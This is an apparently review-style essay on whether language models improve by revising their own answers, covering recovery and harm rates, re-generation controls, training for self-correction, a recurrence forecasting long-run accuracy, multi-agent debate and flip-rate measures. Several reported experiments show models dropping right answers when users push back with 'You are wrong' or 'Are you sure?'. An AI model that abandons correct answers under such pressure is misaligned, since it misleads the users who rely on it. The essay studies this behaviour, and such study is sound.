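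On MalAlgoQA, the annotators saw a mathematics question with a selected answer, which could be wrong, and chose which of four rationales best explained that answer. They did not have to solve the problem. The score for film ratings is the mean squared error, so lower is better. The table compares fresh attempts with revisions of the model's own answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Film ratings, error: fresh / revised | MalAlgoQA: fresh / revised | TISER: fresh / revised |
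|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.75 / 1.88 | 73.8% / 74.2% | 47.1% / 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.97 / 2.24 | 76.7% / 76.2% | 49.4% / 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 / 2.05 | 82.9% / 80.9% | 53.0% / 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.74 / 2.01 | 79.4% / 79.2% | 52.6% / 52.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.81 / 1.96 | 95.7% / 95.4% | 54.0% / 53.6% |

On film ratings, revision was worse than a fresh attempt for all five models. The differences were far too consistent to be chance, although the wording of the prompt caused part of the loss. On the other two tasks, revision and a fresh attempt scored nearly the same, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with revision on MalAlgoQA and better on TISER. The TISER gain is significant even after correcting for fifteen comparisons. But the significance tests only account for variation between runs on the same questions. The gain was 1.8 points, or fewer than five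 of TISER's 250 questions, and it might not appear on a different set of 250.

Revision did not improve the scores of two newer models on MalAlgoQA. Over five runs, GPT-5.2 went from 84.2% to 83.1% after revision and GPT-5-mini from 96.8% to 96.4%. The first drop is about three standard errors and the second is within the noise. Tao and colleagues report no re-generation scores for these two models, so we can't compare revising an answer with generating a new one.

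### Why the people improved

The human annotators improved on every task. Their average error on film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00, and their accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on MalAlgoQA and from 38.2% to 40.0% on TISER. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and more of their changes were improvements.

Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that people revise their answers while models merely re-generate them. But only the models took the re-generation test, so nobody knows whether the same people would have improved by answering a second time without seeing their first answers. People also had more room to improve on film ratings, since their first attempts were worse than any model's. The annotators' majority vote rose from 90.3% to 97.6% on MalAlgoQA, but it may have had more votes to draw on the second time. Tao and colleagues' analysis of agreement counts about twice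 as many annotations per question in the second pass, because it includes people who revised someone else's answer.

The cross-revision tests support the re-generation account better. People made other annotators' answers better, or at least no worse, in nearly every combination of source and task. The models' success depended on whose answer they received. On film ratings, they nearly always made one another's answers worse but often improved the human ones, which were weaker to begin with. On MalAlgoQA, only DeepSeek R1 improved answers from most sources, and it helped more when the source was weaker.

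A reviser that ignores the earlier answer and gives its own would produce this pattern. It would change accuracy by its own score minus the source model's score. DeepSeek R1 scores about 95% on its own, so it could raise the accuracy of Mistral Large's answers by 20 points without finding any errors in them.

On MalAlgoQA, however, the models changed their wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as their right ones, which Tao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models detect their errors. But re-generation would also produce a gap. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would change 95% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones on a fresh attempt, a ratio of 19, without detecting any errors. Real models fail repeatedly on the same questions, which would lower the ratio, so error detection may explain some of the observed gap. Comparing the observed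 ratio with the ratio from the re-generation runs would show how much.

### Can revision help without new information?

Tao and colleagues also offer a reason why unaided revision should fail. A model's first answer depends on the question and on chance, so someone who knows the question learns nothing more about the right answer by reading it. A revision draws only on the question and that first answer, so, they argue, it can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer.

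The premise is sound, but it doesn't limit accuracy in tasks like arithmetic. The question about the $80 item already determines its answer, so in information-theoretic terms there was no uncertainty to reduce, even before the model's first attempt. A model can still answer $84 because it calculates incorrectly. Writing out the steps of a long multiplication also adds no information about the product, yet it helps people and models get it right. The argument would also apply to the human annotators when they reread their own answers without new information.

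Film ratings are different because a review doesn't fully determine the number its writer chose. This limits how accurately any reader can infer the rating, but a model's first rating may not have reached that limit.

The measurements of "information gain" also add no separate evidence. Tao and colleagues estimate it from the change in the logarithm of the right answer's probability, so a fall from 80% to 70% counts as −0.19 bits. They acknowledge that this restates the change in accuracy on another scale.

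A natural reply to the argument is that a second pass gives the model more computation, which can draw out an answer its training already made possible. Lee's experiment is the best evidence for this. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the same challenge whether they were right or wrong: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied the length of the reply the model could write before its final answer, and kept the questions and nearly all the first answers the same.

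| Model and benchmark | Reply limit in tokens | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |

The challenge was pushback rather than a neutral request, but it gave no information about which answers were wrong. More room to reason was enough to turn a loss into a gain. The experiment can't show that the model benefited from revising, because Lee took the first answer as a single letter, before the model had written any reasoning. The long reply was its first chance to work the problem out. A fresh attempt with the same 1,024 tokens might have done just as well, but Lee did not run one.

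An older result suggests that it would. In one of their tests on CommonSenseQA, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer without reasoning and then review its answer, giving its reasons before its verdict. Accuracy rose from 75.35% to 75.92%, exactly what the model scored when it reasoned step by step on the first attempt. When the verdict came before the reasons, accuracy fell to 74.77%. These differences represent only a few questions, but the pattern fits Lee's.

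It also exposes a weakness in Tao and colleagues' design. Their prompts asked for the answer first, followed by a comment of one or two sentences, so four of their five main models could do almost no computation before giving a revised answer. The exception is DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. Revision didn't help it on TISER, where it was wrong almost half the time, but one model's result on one task is weak evidence against the value of extra computation.

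### Where checking is easier than solving

If revision helps by adding computation, it should help most on problems where checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested this with Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find, but it can be checked by substituting the values.

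All five models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%. Claude Haiku corrected 74% of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones. It also gained slightly, from 11.0% to 13.5%, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. But there it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers and lost 77% of its right ones, which looks much more like guessing again.

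The experiment has no re-generation control, though one would have shown little at temperature zero. A better comparison would be a first prompt that tells the model to check its assignment before answering. Even so, a harm rate near zero is hard to get by answering again without checking, so the SAT results are probably the clearest case of models checking their work.

There is also evidence that models don't always use their ability to correct errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents models with an error either as part of their own output or as someone else's, and they miss many errors in their own output that they would fix in someone else's. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% over fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. "Wait" carries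 no information about the right answer, so missing information can't explain the failures. But these tests measure only recovery from errors, and a habit of saying "Wait" could also lead a model to abandon right answers.

### Training models to correct themselves

Training for right answers does not reliably produce a model that corrects wrong ones. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, so the model can get the full reward for a second answer by making its first as good as possible and then repeating it. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) found that, in standard training runs, models that work with images changed a wrong answer to a right one in at most 0.3% of samples, even when "Wait" was inserted by hand.

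*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method designed to prevent this. The first stage rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so that the two become less tightly linked. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a matching penalty for making a right one wrong. At test time the model gets no hint about whether its first answer is right.

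On MATH, a set of competition problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After training, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Kumar and colleagues report gains and losses as shares of all problems, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with R and H. After conversion, the recovery rate R rose from 9.7% to 14.5% and the harm rate H fell from 30.0% to 2.3%. The effect of revision improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4, and 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

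On programming problems, most of the added gain came instead from more recoveries. With Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a small programming benchmark, the gain from revision grew from 3.0 to 12.2 points, and more recoveries accounted for 7.3 of the additional 9.2 points.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with fresh attempts, allowing 32 solutions per problem in each case. A majority vote over independent solutions improved accuracy by 7.4 points. When half of the 32 were first solutions and half were revisions of them, accuracy improved by 10.5 points. This shows that revision can be more than re-generation, at least for a model trained to revise.

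Later work shows how much accuracy still depends on knowing when to stop revising. In *REVES*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected chains of attempts in which a model failed and then succeeded. They used the failed attempts to create two kinds of training exercise, one in revising an answer and the other in judging whether an answer is right. The table gives accuracy for their trained Qwen2.5-7B with up to four attempts.

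| Benchmark | One attempt | Stops when the answer key confirms success | Stops by its own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.9% | 25.9% | 19.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 22.3% | 15.1% |
| MATH500 | 76.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% |

The harm rate is zero by design when the answer key is used. Without the key, the model kept about half the gain on the two small AIME competition sets and none on MATH500.

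In programming, tests are a realistic substitute for the answer key. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiments on LiveCodeBench, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 23.0% of problems by successive revision and 27.8% by choosing among independent attempts. With their own training, the two methods performed about equally, at 29.5% and 29.3%. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair guided by error messages matched or beat independent attempts for three of four models and used fewer tokens for all four. Both experiments gave the models information that intrinsic revision lacks, so they support Tao and colleagues' advice to invest in outside checks more than they support intrinsic revision.

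Training can also improve a model somewhat without any outside answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using only the model's own verdicts on its solutions. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round and to 44.8% with the most elaborate method, while training with the true solutions reached 53.3%. The gain came from computation alone, which one would not expect from the information theory argument. The remaining gap of 8.5 points is the improvement that the model's own judgment could not supply.

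## Predicting accuracy over many rounds

The recovery rate R and the harm rate H describe a single revision. If both stay the same in every round, they also predict how accuracy will change over later rounds and where it will settle. The calculation is short, but it is harder to judge when the prediction is reliable.

### The recurrence and its long-run accuracy

Let A(t) be the accuracy at round t. The right answers at the next round are the right ones that survive revision plus the wrong ones that recover:

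A(t+1) = A(t)(1 − H) + (1 − A(t))R

In the example of 100 questions, the first revision took accuracy from 0.70 to 0.69. With the same rates (H = 0.10 and R = 0.20), round 2 gives 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.683 and round 3 gives 0.678. Each loss is smaller than the one before, because the model has fewer right answers left to spoil and more wrong ones to fix. Accuracy stops falling when losses equal gains, A × H = (1 − A) × R, and solving for A gives the *long-run accuracy*:

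A* = R / (R + H)

This is the break-even point for a single revision, 66.7% in the example. If one revision leaves accuracy unchanged, the next one will too. Accuracy rises or falls toward this value, depending on whether the model starts below or above it.

Subtracting A* from both sides of the recurrence shows how fast this happens:

A(t) − A* = (1 − H − R)^t × (A(0) − A*)

The *convergence factor*, 1 − H − R, is 0.7 in the example. Each revision leaves 70% of the remaining gap, so the initial 3.3 points shrink to 1.1 after three revisions. Individual answers keep changing even at 66.7% accuracy, where the model would lose about seven right answers per round and recover about seven others.

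A factor close to 1 means the model rarely changes whether its answers are right, so accuracy moves slowly. With a factor of 0, accuracy reaches its long-run value in one round. If R and H add up to more than 1, the factor is negative and accuracy alternates above and below its long-run value. Suppose a model reverses 90% of its yes-or-no answers whenever someone asks it to reconsider. Starting from 70%, its accuracy would drop to 34%, rise to 63% and drop again.

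### Projections from published counts

Zhang published the counts needed for this calculation. The models revised only once, so the last two columns of this table are projections.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one revision | Projected long-run accuracy | Convergence factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 65% | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 87% | 0.60 |
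| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 87.6% | 94% | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 92% | 0.57 |

One Llama model's accuracy rises with revision and the other's falls, because the first starts far below its long-run accuracy and the second starts slightly above. The smaller model would reach about 55% after two revisions and 60% after three. But Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured 73.9% for the same model's single answers on GSM8K in *Debate or Vote*. If the projection is right, no number of revisions under Zhang's procedure would make the model as accurate as it is when it answers a better first prompt once.

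Long-run accuracy is a ratio of two estimates, so it can be very uncertain. Zhang's 95% interval for the small Llama model's harm rate runs from 14.2% to 24.3%. Changing only the harm rate across that range moves the projected long-run accuracy from 71% to 59%. The projection for the example of 100 questions is far more uncertain because it rests on only six recoveries and seven losses. An approximate 95% interval for its long-run accuracy runs from 42% to 85%.

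### Testing the forecast over five rounds

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this recurrence and tested it with eight models and eight datasets. In each of five rounds, the model saw only the question and its last answer. They sampled five responses per question, estimated the starting accuracy and both rates from a single revision, and compared the predicted curve with the measured one.

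The two curves lie close together in the graphs, and R and H stayed nearly constant across rounds for Llama 3 8B. The experiments cover only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, mainly Llama 3 8B and GLM-4 9B on various datasets and all eight models on BoolQ. The paper gives no numerical measure of the fit.

They call R / (R + H) an "upper bound", but it is one only for a model whose accuracy starts below it. When they changed the prompt to "Are you sure?", Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K started above its long-run value and fell toward it.

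In another experiment, they gave Llama 3 8B mixtures of right and wrong answers to revise, with starting accuracies of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. All six curves converged on the same accuracy. This confirms the formula's surprising prediction that final accuracy doesn't depend on starting accuracy, but it is a weak test of whether a single pair of rates describes the whole dataset. If every question had its own constant rates, each would still approach its own long-run value from any start, so the six averages would still converge, though they might not converge on the value calculated from the pooled rates.

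Yang and colleagues' formula for estimating R on multiple-choice questions is also odd. As printed, it adds up the probabilities of giving each wrong answer and then recovering, but it doesn't divide by the total probability of a wrong answer. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, this would make R only 30% of its true value. The omission may be a misprint, because an error that large should have made the fit poor.

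### Nine follow-ups and an unchanged repeat

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. They asked models 2,985 multiple-choice questions from MathQA, a set of math word problems, and then sent the same follow-up nine times in one conversation. The temperature was zero and the models had to reply with a single letter. The table compares the largest fall in accuracy at any later turn with the projected long-run fall, both in percentage points.

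| Model | Follow-up | First answer | Largest measured fall | Projected long-run fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | "Think again" | 30.3% | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | "Are you sure?" | 31.6% | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | "You are wrong" | 31.5% | 12.4 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Think again" | 40.7% | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "Are you sure?" | 41.4% | 5.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | "You are wrong" | 41.0% | 11.9 | 11.1 |

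The projected and measured falls are within three points of each other in five of the six rows. For Gemini with "Are you sure?", the projected fall is 15.6 points, three times the largest one measured. Both figures could be right if convergence were very slow. Gemini would need a convergence factor of about 0.96 to fall only five points in nine revisions, and it would take about 16 revisions to reach half the projected fall. Nine rounds are too few to tell whether the rest of the fall would happen.

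He and colleagues estimated the rates from 80% of the questions and predicted the accuracy on the remaining 20%. For "Think again", the prediction for the last turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1 nano and 3.8 points for Gemini. The Gemini error is large compared with a total fall of about ten points, though some of it may be sampling noise, since the 20% contained only about 600 questions.

As a control, they repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini nine times without any follow-up wording. Accuracy varied by 0.2 to 2.8 points across turns, so the falls of more than ten points under "Think again" and "You are wrong" are very likely due to the follow-ups rather than repetition alone. The evidence is weaker for "Are you sure?", because its five-point fall is not far outside the control's range and the experiment has no error bars.

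The models may have been guessing much of the time, since they could not reason before answering. Suppose a model changes any answer with probability s and picks the replacement at random from the other k − 1 options. Then H = s and R = s / (k − 1), so long-run accuracy is 1/k however often the model changes its answers. MathQA has five options, so chance accuracy is 20%, and GPT-4.1 nano fell as low as 19.1% under the "You are wrong" prompt.

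Guessing can also raise a score that starts below chance. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points under all three follow-ups. He et al. suggest that random switching caused the gain, so evaluators should be cautious about calling such a gain self-correction.

Models that were allowed to reason also lost accuracy in a related test, in which each of five follow-ups included a reworded version of the question. On MathQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 81.6% to 72.5% with "Think again" and from 80.4% to 50.0% with "You are wrong". On MMLU, GPT-4o lost 2.5 and 5.4 points, respectively. The "You are wrong" results mainly measure how well a model resists pushback.

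### Why the rates change

The recurrence treats all wrong answers as equally easy to correct. In practice, a model fixes the easy ones first, so the hard ones make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong. Half of them have a 0.4 chance of recovery in each round, and the other half have none, so the average recovery rate starts at 0.20. After one round, about nine of the easy errors and all 15 of the hard ones remain, and the average for these questions falls to 9 × 0.4 / 24 = 0.15. After another round it is about 0.11.

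If revision never made a right answer wrong, the formula with a constant R of 0.20 would predict that accuracy eventually reaches 100%. The true limit would be 85%, because 15 errors are never corrected. The formula probably also overestimates the limit for SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' training method. The rates after training on competition problems imply a long-run accuracy of 86%, but the model scored 64.4% after one revision. Further rounds are unlikely to bring it near 86%, because many of the remaining problems are probably too hard for it.

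The harm rate H also changes between rounds. It falls as the more fragile correct answers are lost, but newly recovered answers may be more fragile than answers that were right from the start, which would raise it. The pooled formula can therefore predict accuracy that is too high or too low.

The recurrence also assumes that the next result depends only on whether the current answer is right. Yang and colleagues made this more plausible by showing the model only its last answer. When the model sees the whole conversation, its earlier attempts can also affect the next result.

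In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models revise texts to meet requirements such as an exact word count, and a program reported every remaining violation after each draft. Of the exact-length attempts that failed, 84.8% contained at least one draft identical to an earlier one. Among attempts still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for the size of the current error. This could simply be because harder cases lead to more repetition.

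An intervention by Jiang and colleagues gives better evidence that two identical drafts can have different prospects because of what came before them. They took attempts at exact-length tasks in which the model had begun to repeat itself, and continued each attempt with and without the earlier conversation. Both continuations had the same current draft, feedback and number of revisions left. Removing the history made Llama 3.1 8B 42.2 percentage points more likely to escape the repetition at the next step, and GLM-4 9B 49.2 points more likely. Final success rates rose much less, by 10.8 and 5.0 points respectively. On other tasks, removing the history sometimes made escape less likely.

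Rates are specific to a prompt, so a procedure that changes its instruction from round to round needs separate rates for each instruction. Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest long-run accuracy, which can be poor advice for a short procedure. The rates that the same group had measured for Llama 3 8B imply long-run accuracies of 76% for a prompt that repeats the question and 79% for one that stresses confidence. If initial accuracy is 60%, however, repeating the question would give higher accuracy after one revision (66.3% against 63.6%), and the confidence prompt would not be more accurate until the ninth. Evaluators should compare prompts at the number of rounds the product will use.

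Complete records make these assumptions easy to check. One check is to calculate R and H separately for each round and see whether they drift. Another is to split the answers that are right at round 1 into those that were right from the start and those corrected in round 1, then compare how often round 2 makes each group wrong. If the two rates differ clearly, current correctness is not enough to predict the next round. The most useful test is to forecast later rounds from the first revision and compare the forecast with measured accuracy on new questions.

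### The latest answer and the best answer so far

A chain of revisions has several answers, and a score depends on which of them count. *Latest-answer accuracy* is the share of questions that are right at the final round. *Ever-correct accuracy* is the share that were right at any round, even if the model later dropped the right answer. With constant rates, the latter is:

1 − (1 − A(0))(1 − R)^t

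After three revisions in the worked case, the model has given the right answer at least once on 1 − 0.3 × 0.8³ = 84.6% of questions, but its latest answer is right on only 67.8%. On about 17 of every 100 questions, the model found the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

The harm rate doesn't appear in the formula, so ever-correct accuracy can only rise. If a program picks one of four options at random in every round, its latest answer is always right on 25% of the questions, but after three revisions it has been right at least once on 68% of them. When a procedure stops at the first right answer, its score is ever-correct accuracy. Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect checker by stopping this way, and accuracy rose toward 100%, as the formula predicts.

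Ever-correct accuracy is a fair measure when the checker will also be available in use. For example, a program can count the words in a customer's draft just as it can in an experiment, so Jiang and colleagues were right to stop at the first success. The measure is misleading when only an answer key could identify the correct answer, because a user would receive the latest answer even if an earlier one was correct.

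The share of questions whose correctness never falls from one round to the next is a direct measure of consistency across rounds, which neither score shows. The rates in the worked case imply the following paths over three revisions.

| Path from round 0 to round 3 | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right in every round | 51.0% |
| Wrong at first, then right until the end | 13.0% |
| Wrong in every round | 15.4% |
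| Right answer lost at least once | 20.6% |

Correctness never falls in the first three rows, so consistency across rounds is 79.4%. Of that, 15.4 points come from questions the model never got right. Consistency can only stay the same or fall as rounds are added, so values are comparable only between procedures with the same number of rounds.

### Gains over several rounds

The clearest small gains without feedback come from reasoning models. In *Think Twice*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models the original question and their previous final answer, without the reasoning behind it, and asked them to answer again. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, did this three times.

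| Benchmark | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.3% | 82.1% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.9% | 67.2% | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.0% | 64.7% | 65.2% | 66.0% |

The AIME gains of 1.8, 0.7 and 0.3 points shrink by a factor of about 0.4 each time, as the recurrence predicts. This pattern points to a limit near 83.3%, so further rounds would add almost nothing. The gains on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench are less regular.

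Tian and colleagues tested four other models with a single revision. Across all five models and four benchmarks, the first revision raised accuracy in 19 of 20 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Chance probably doesn't explain this result, and neither does the effect of a fresh attempt, which leaves expected accuracy unchanged. But some first attempts may have hit the token limit, and the experiment didn't compare revision with a majority vote. QwQ-32B's four AIME answers together used about three times as many tokens as its first, so a vote over three independent answers would have used about the same number.

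*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with voting. The procedure generates eight independent solutions, revises each four times and takes a vote over the results. It beat a vote over eight unrevised solutions in 18 of 20 comparisons across four small models and five mathematics benchmarks. The comparison is unequal, because each revision needs three model calls (one to continue the solution, one to criticize it and one to correct it), so the procedure uses 104 calls against eight. Bilal and colleagues argue that extra samples mostly repeat the same lines of reasoning. That is a reason to expect little from a larger vote, but the larger vote still needs to be tested.

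More rounds did not reliably help there. On the AMC competition problems, Ministral 8B scored 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% with two, three, four and five revisions of eight solutions, respectively. Each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the scores show no clear trend.

Training can make revision more useful, but most of the benefit still comes early. *From Stages to States* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained three image-and-text models to build on correct reasoning and repair wrong reasoning, using data that included examples of the models' own earlier output. On M³CoT, a benchmark of questions about images, the first revision raised accuracy by 1.99 to 3.62 points. Accuracy in the best of nine rounds was 2.16 to 4.91 points above the initial level.

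Yu and colleagues report peak accuracy, which slightly inflates the larger figures. Picking the best of nine fluctuating scores after seeing the answers usually gives a higher number than fixing the round in advance. The gain from the first revision avoids this problem. On their own benchmark, VersaCoT-10K, the full procedure at its best round scored only 0.75 to 0.85 points higher than a single additional pass by the same trained models.

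Exact feedback can produce much larger gains. Jiang and colleagues allowed models up to eight revisions on three kinds of text task, each with 480 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average success rate of 99.8% and Claude Opus 5 with 99.0%, while Qwen3 32B reached 56.0% and Qwen3 1.7B 17.4%. Success on exact-length tasks kept rising into the later rounds for several models. On tasks that combined a sentence count with other limits, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

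When Llama 3.1 8B and other small models revised the same drafts, Llama succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often, so better first drafts don't fully explain the differences. Even a complete and correct list of errors is of limited use to a model that can't turn it into the right edit. For example, Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when given feedback to cut up to ten words or add up to 20.

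Recent models may still correct few errors without such feedback. *AhaPro* (2026) compares the first answer a model favors while reasoning about a picture puzzle with its final answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of 203 wrong answers and changed four right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. These changes happened within a single response, before the model had given a round 0 answer, so their rates can't be used to forecast accuracy over many rounds.

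### Debate between copies of a model

In multi-agent debate, copies of a model revise their answers after reading one another's. Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated rounds of debate leave each copy's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. Its value can rise or fall, but its expected next value is always its current value.

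A small example shows why. Suppose a copy's belief consists of ten imaginary votes, six for the right answer, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from copies with the same belief and adds one vote for each. On average, three of the five are right, and the new belief is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 60%. A lucky round with five right answers would raise it to 73%, and an unlucky one with a single right answer would lower it to 47%, but these changes cancel out on average.

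The same result follows from recovery and harm rates. If every copy in a group with accuracy A adopted the answer of a randomly chosen peer, a wrong copy would recover with probability A and a right one would go wrong with probability 1 − A. Gains would be (1 − A) × A and losses A × (1 − A), which are equal at any accuracy. Accuracy would not tend toward a fixed long-run value, because both rates change with the group's accuracy.

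The proof assumes that all copies start with the same belief and give every answer the same weight. The second assumption rules out the main reason to hold a debate, which is that a good argument might persuade more often than a bad one. Choi and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way, using five copies on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

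| Model | Single answer | Vote, no debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 3 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate did best for both models, and longer debates did worse. This is compatible with neutral debate, because voting works by averaging out independent errors, and copies that have read one another's answers no longer make independent errors. If all five copies end up agreeing, the vote is no more accurate than a single answer.

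Some results don't fit neutrality, though. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.4% with a single answer and 99.0% with a vote, but 67.0% after five rounds of debate, so debate seems to have done real harm there. On a few other benchmarks, debate slightly beat the vote. The theorem is therefore best treated as a baseline for debate to improve on.

Later work tries to break the assumptions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take the others' confidence into account. If right answers carry more weight than wrong ones, belief in the right answer tends to rise. In the example with ten imaginary votes, suppose right answers count for 0.8 of a vote on average and wrong ones for 0.5. The expected additions are then 2.4 votes for the right answer and 1.0 for wrong ones, which raises the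 belief from 60% to about 63%. If confidence were higher on wrong answers, the belief would tend to fall.

Zhu and colleagues also generate extra candidates and start the debate with a selection that has as many different answers as possible. This makes at least one copy more likely to start with the right answer. Their proof that this helps assumes that debates with more distinct first answers succeed at least as often, which need not be true. Suppose six of ten candidates give the right answer and the other four give four different wrong ones. The most varied group of five contains one right answer, while a random group would contain three on average. If the debate itself is neutral, starting with fewer right answers is a disadvantage.

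They report that their methods beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. Weighted confidence is a clear reason for such a gain, but it comes from training the models to judge which answers deserve more weight. Extra rounds of discussion alone would not teach them to do this.

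## Measuring whether revisions settle

Accuracy can stay flat while individual answers keep changing. In the worked case (H = 0.10 and R = 0.20), 13.3% of answers switch between right and wrong each round after accuracy has levelled off at 66.7%. Over three of these rounds, about 34% of the questions switch at least once. The total amount of change is higher, because a model can also replace one wrong answer with another, as run E in the grid did when it went from $64 to $84.

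### Counting changes in short answers

The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change at a given round. In the grid, it falls from 60% at round 1 to 40% and then 20%. A flip rate that falls toward zero suggests answers are settling, but if it levels off above zero, some answers keep changing.

The flip rate doesn't show which questions have changing answers. A steady 10% over ten rounds could mean that the answer to every question flips once, or that a tenth of the answers flip every round and the rest never do. To tell these apart, the evaluator also has to count the flips in each chain.

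| Run | Answers | Flips | Returns to an earlier answer | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $84, $80, $80, $80 | 1 | 0 | Round 1 |
| B | $80, $80, $80, $80 | 0 | 0 | None |
| C | $84, $84, $84, $84 | 0 | 0 | None |
| D | $80, $84, $80, $84 | 3 | 2 | Round 3 |
| E | $64, $84, $80, $80 | 2 | 0 | Round 2 |

Runs D and E both change often, but E tries a new answer each time, while D goes back and forth. Repeated returns like D's are called *oscillation*. On a yes-or-no question, every change after the first is a return, so counting returns adds nothing to counting changes. With four options, a model that switches at random goes back to the answer it just left one time in three, so returns are evidence of a real back-and-forth only when they are more common than that.

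The last column doesn't by itself show whether a run has settled. Run E last changed at round 2, but the test ended one revision later, so it might have changed again at round 4. A workable rule is to count a chain as settled after two revisions in a row without a change. By this rule, runs A, B and C have settled, D has not, and the test was too short to tell for E. The choice of two is arbitrary, and some chains will change again afterward, so it is worth running a sample of settled chains for several more rounds to see how many do.

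### Chains that outlast the test

An evaluation may end before a chain of revisions settles, just as a medical trial may end while many patients are still alive. Medical researchers know that each of these patients survived at least until the end of the trial, but not how long they will live. They call such observations *right-censored* and usually handle them with a survival curve. For revisions, the curve uses every chain for as long as the evaluator observed it.

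Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, apply the method to conversations in which a user challenges a right answer up to eight times. The event is the first wrong answer, and conversations with no wrong answer by round 8 are censored. The same arithmetic works for the first flip. Let h(t) be the share of chains that flip at round t among those that have not flipped before. The share still unflipped after round t is then:

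S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

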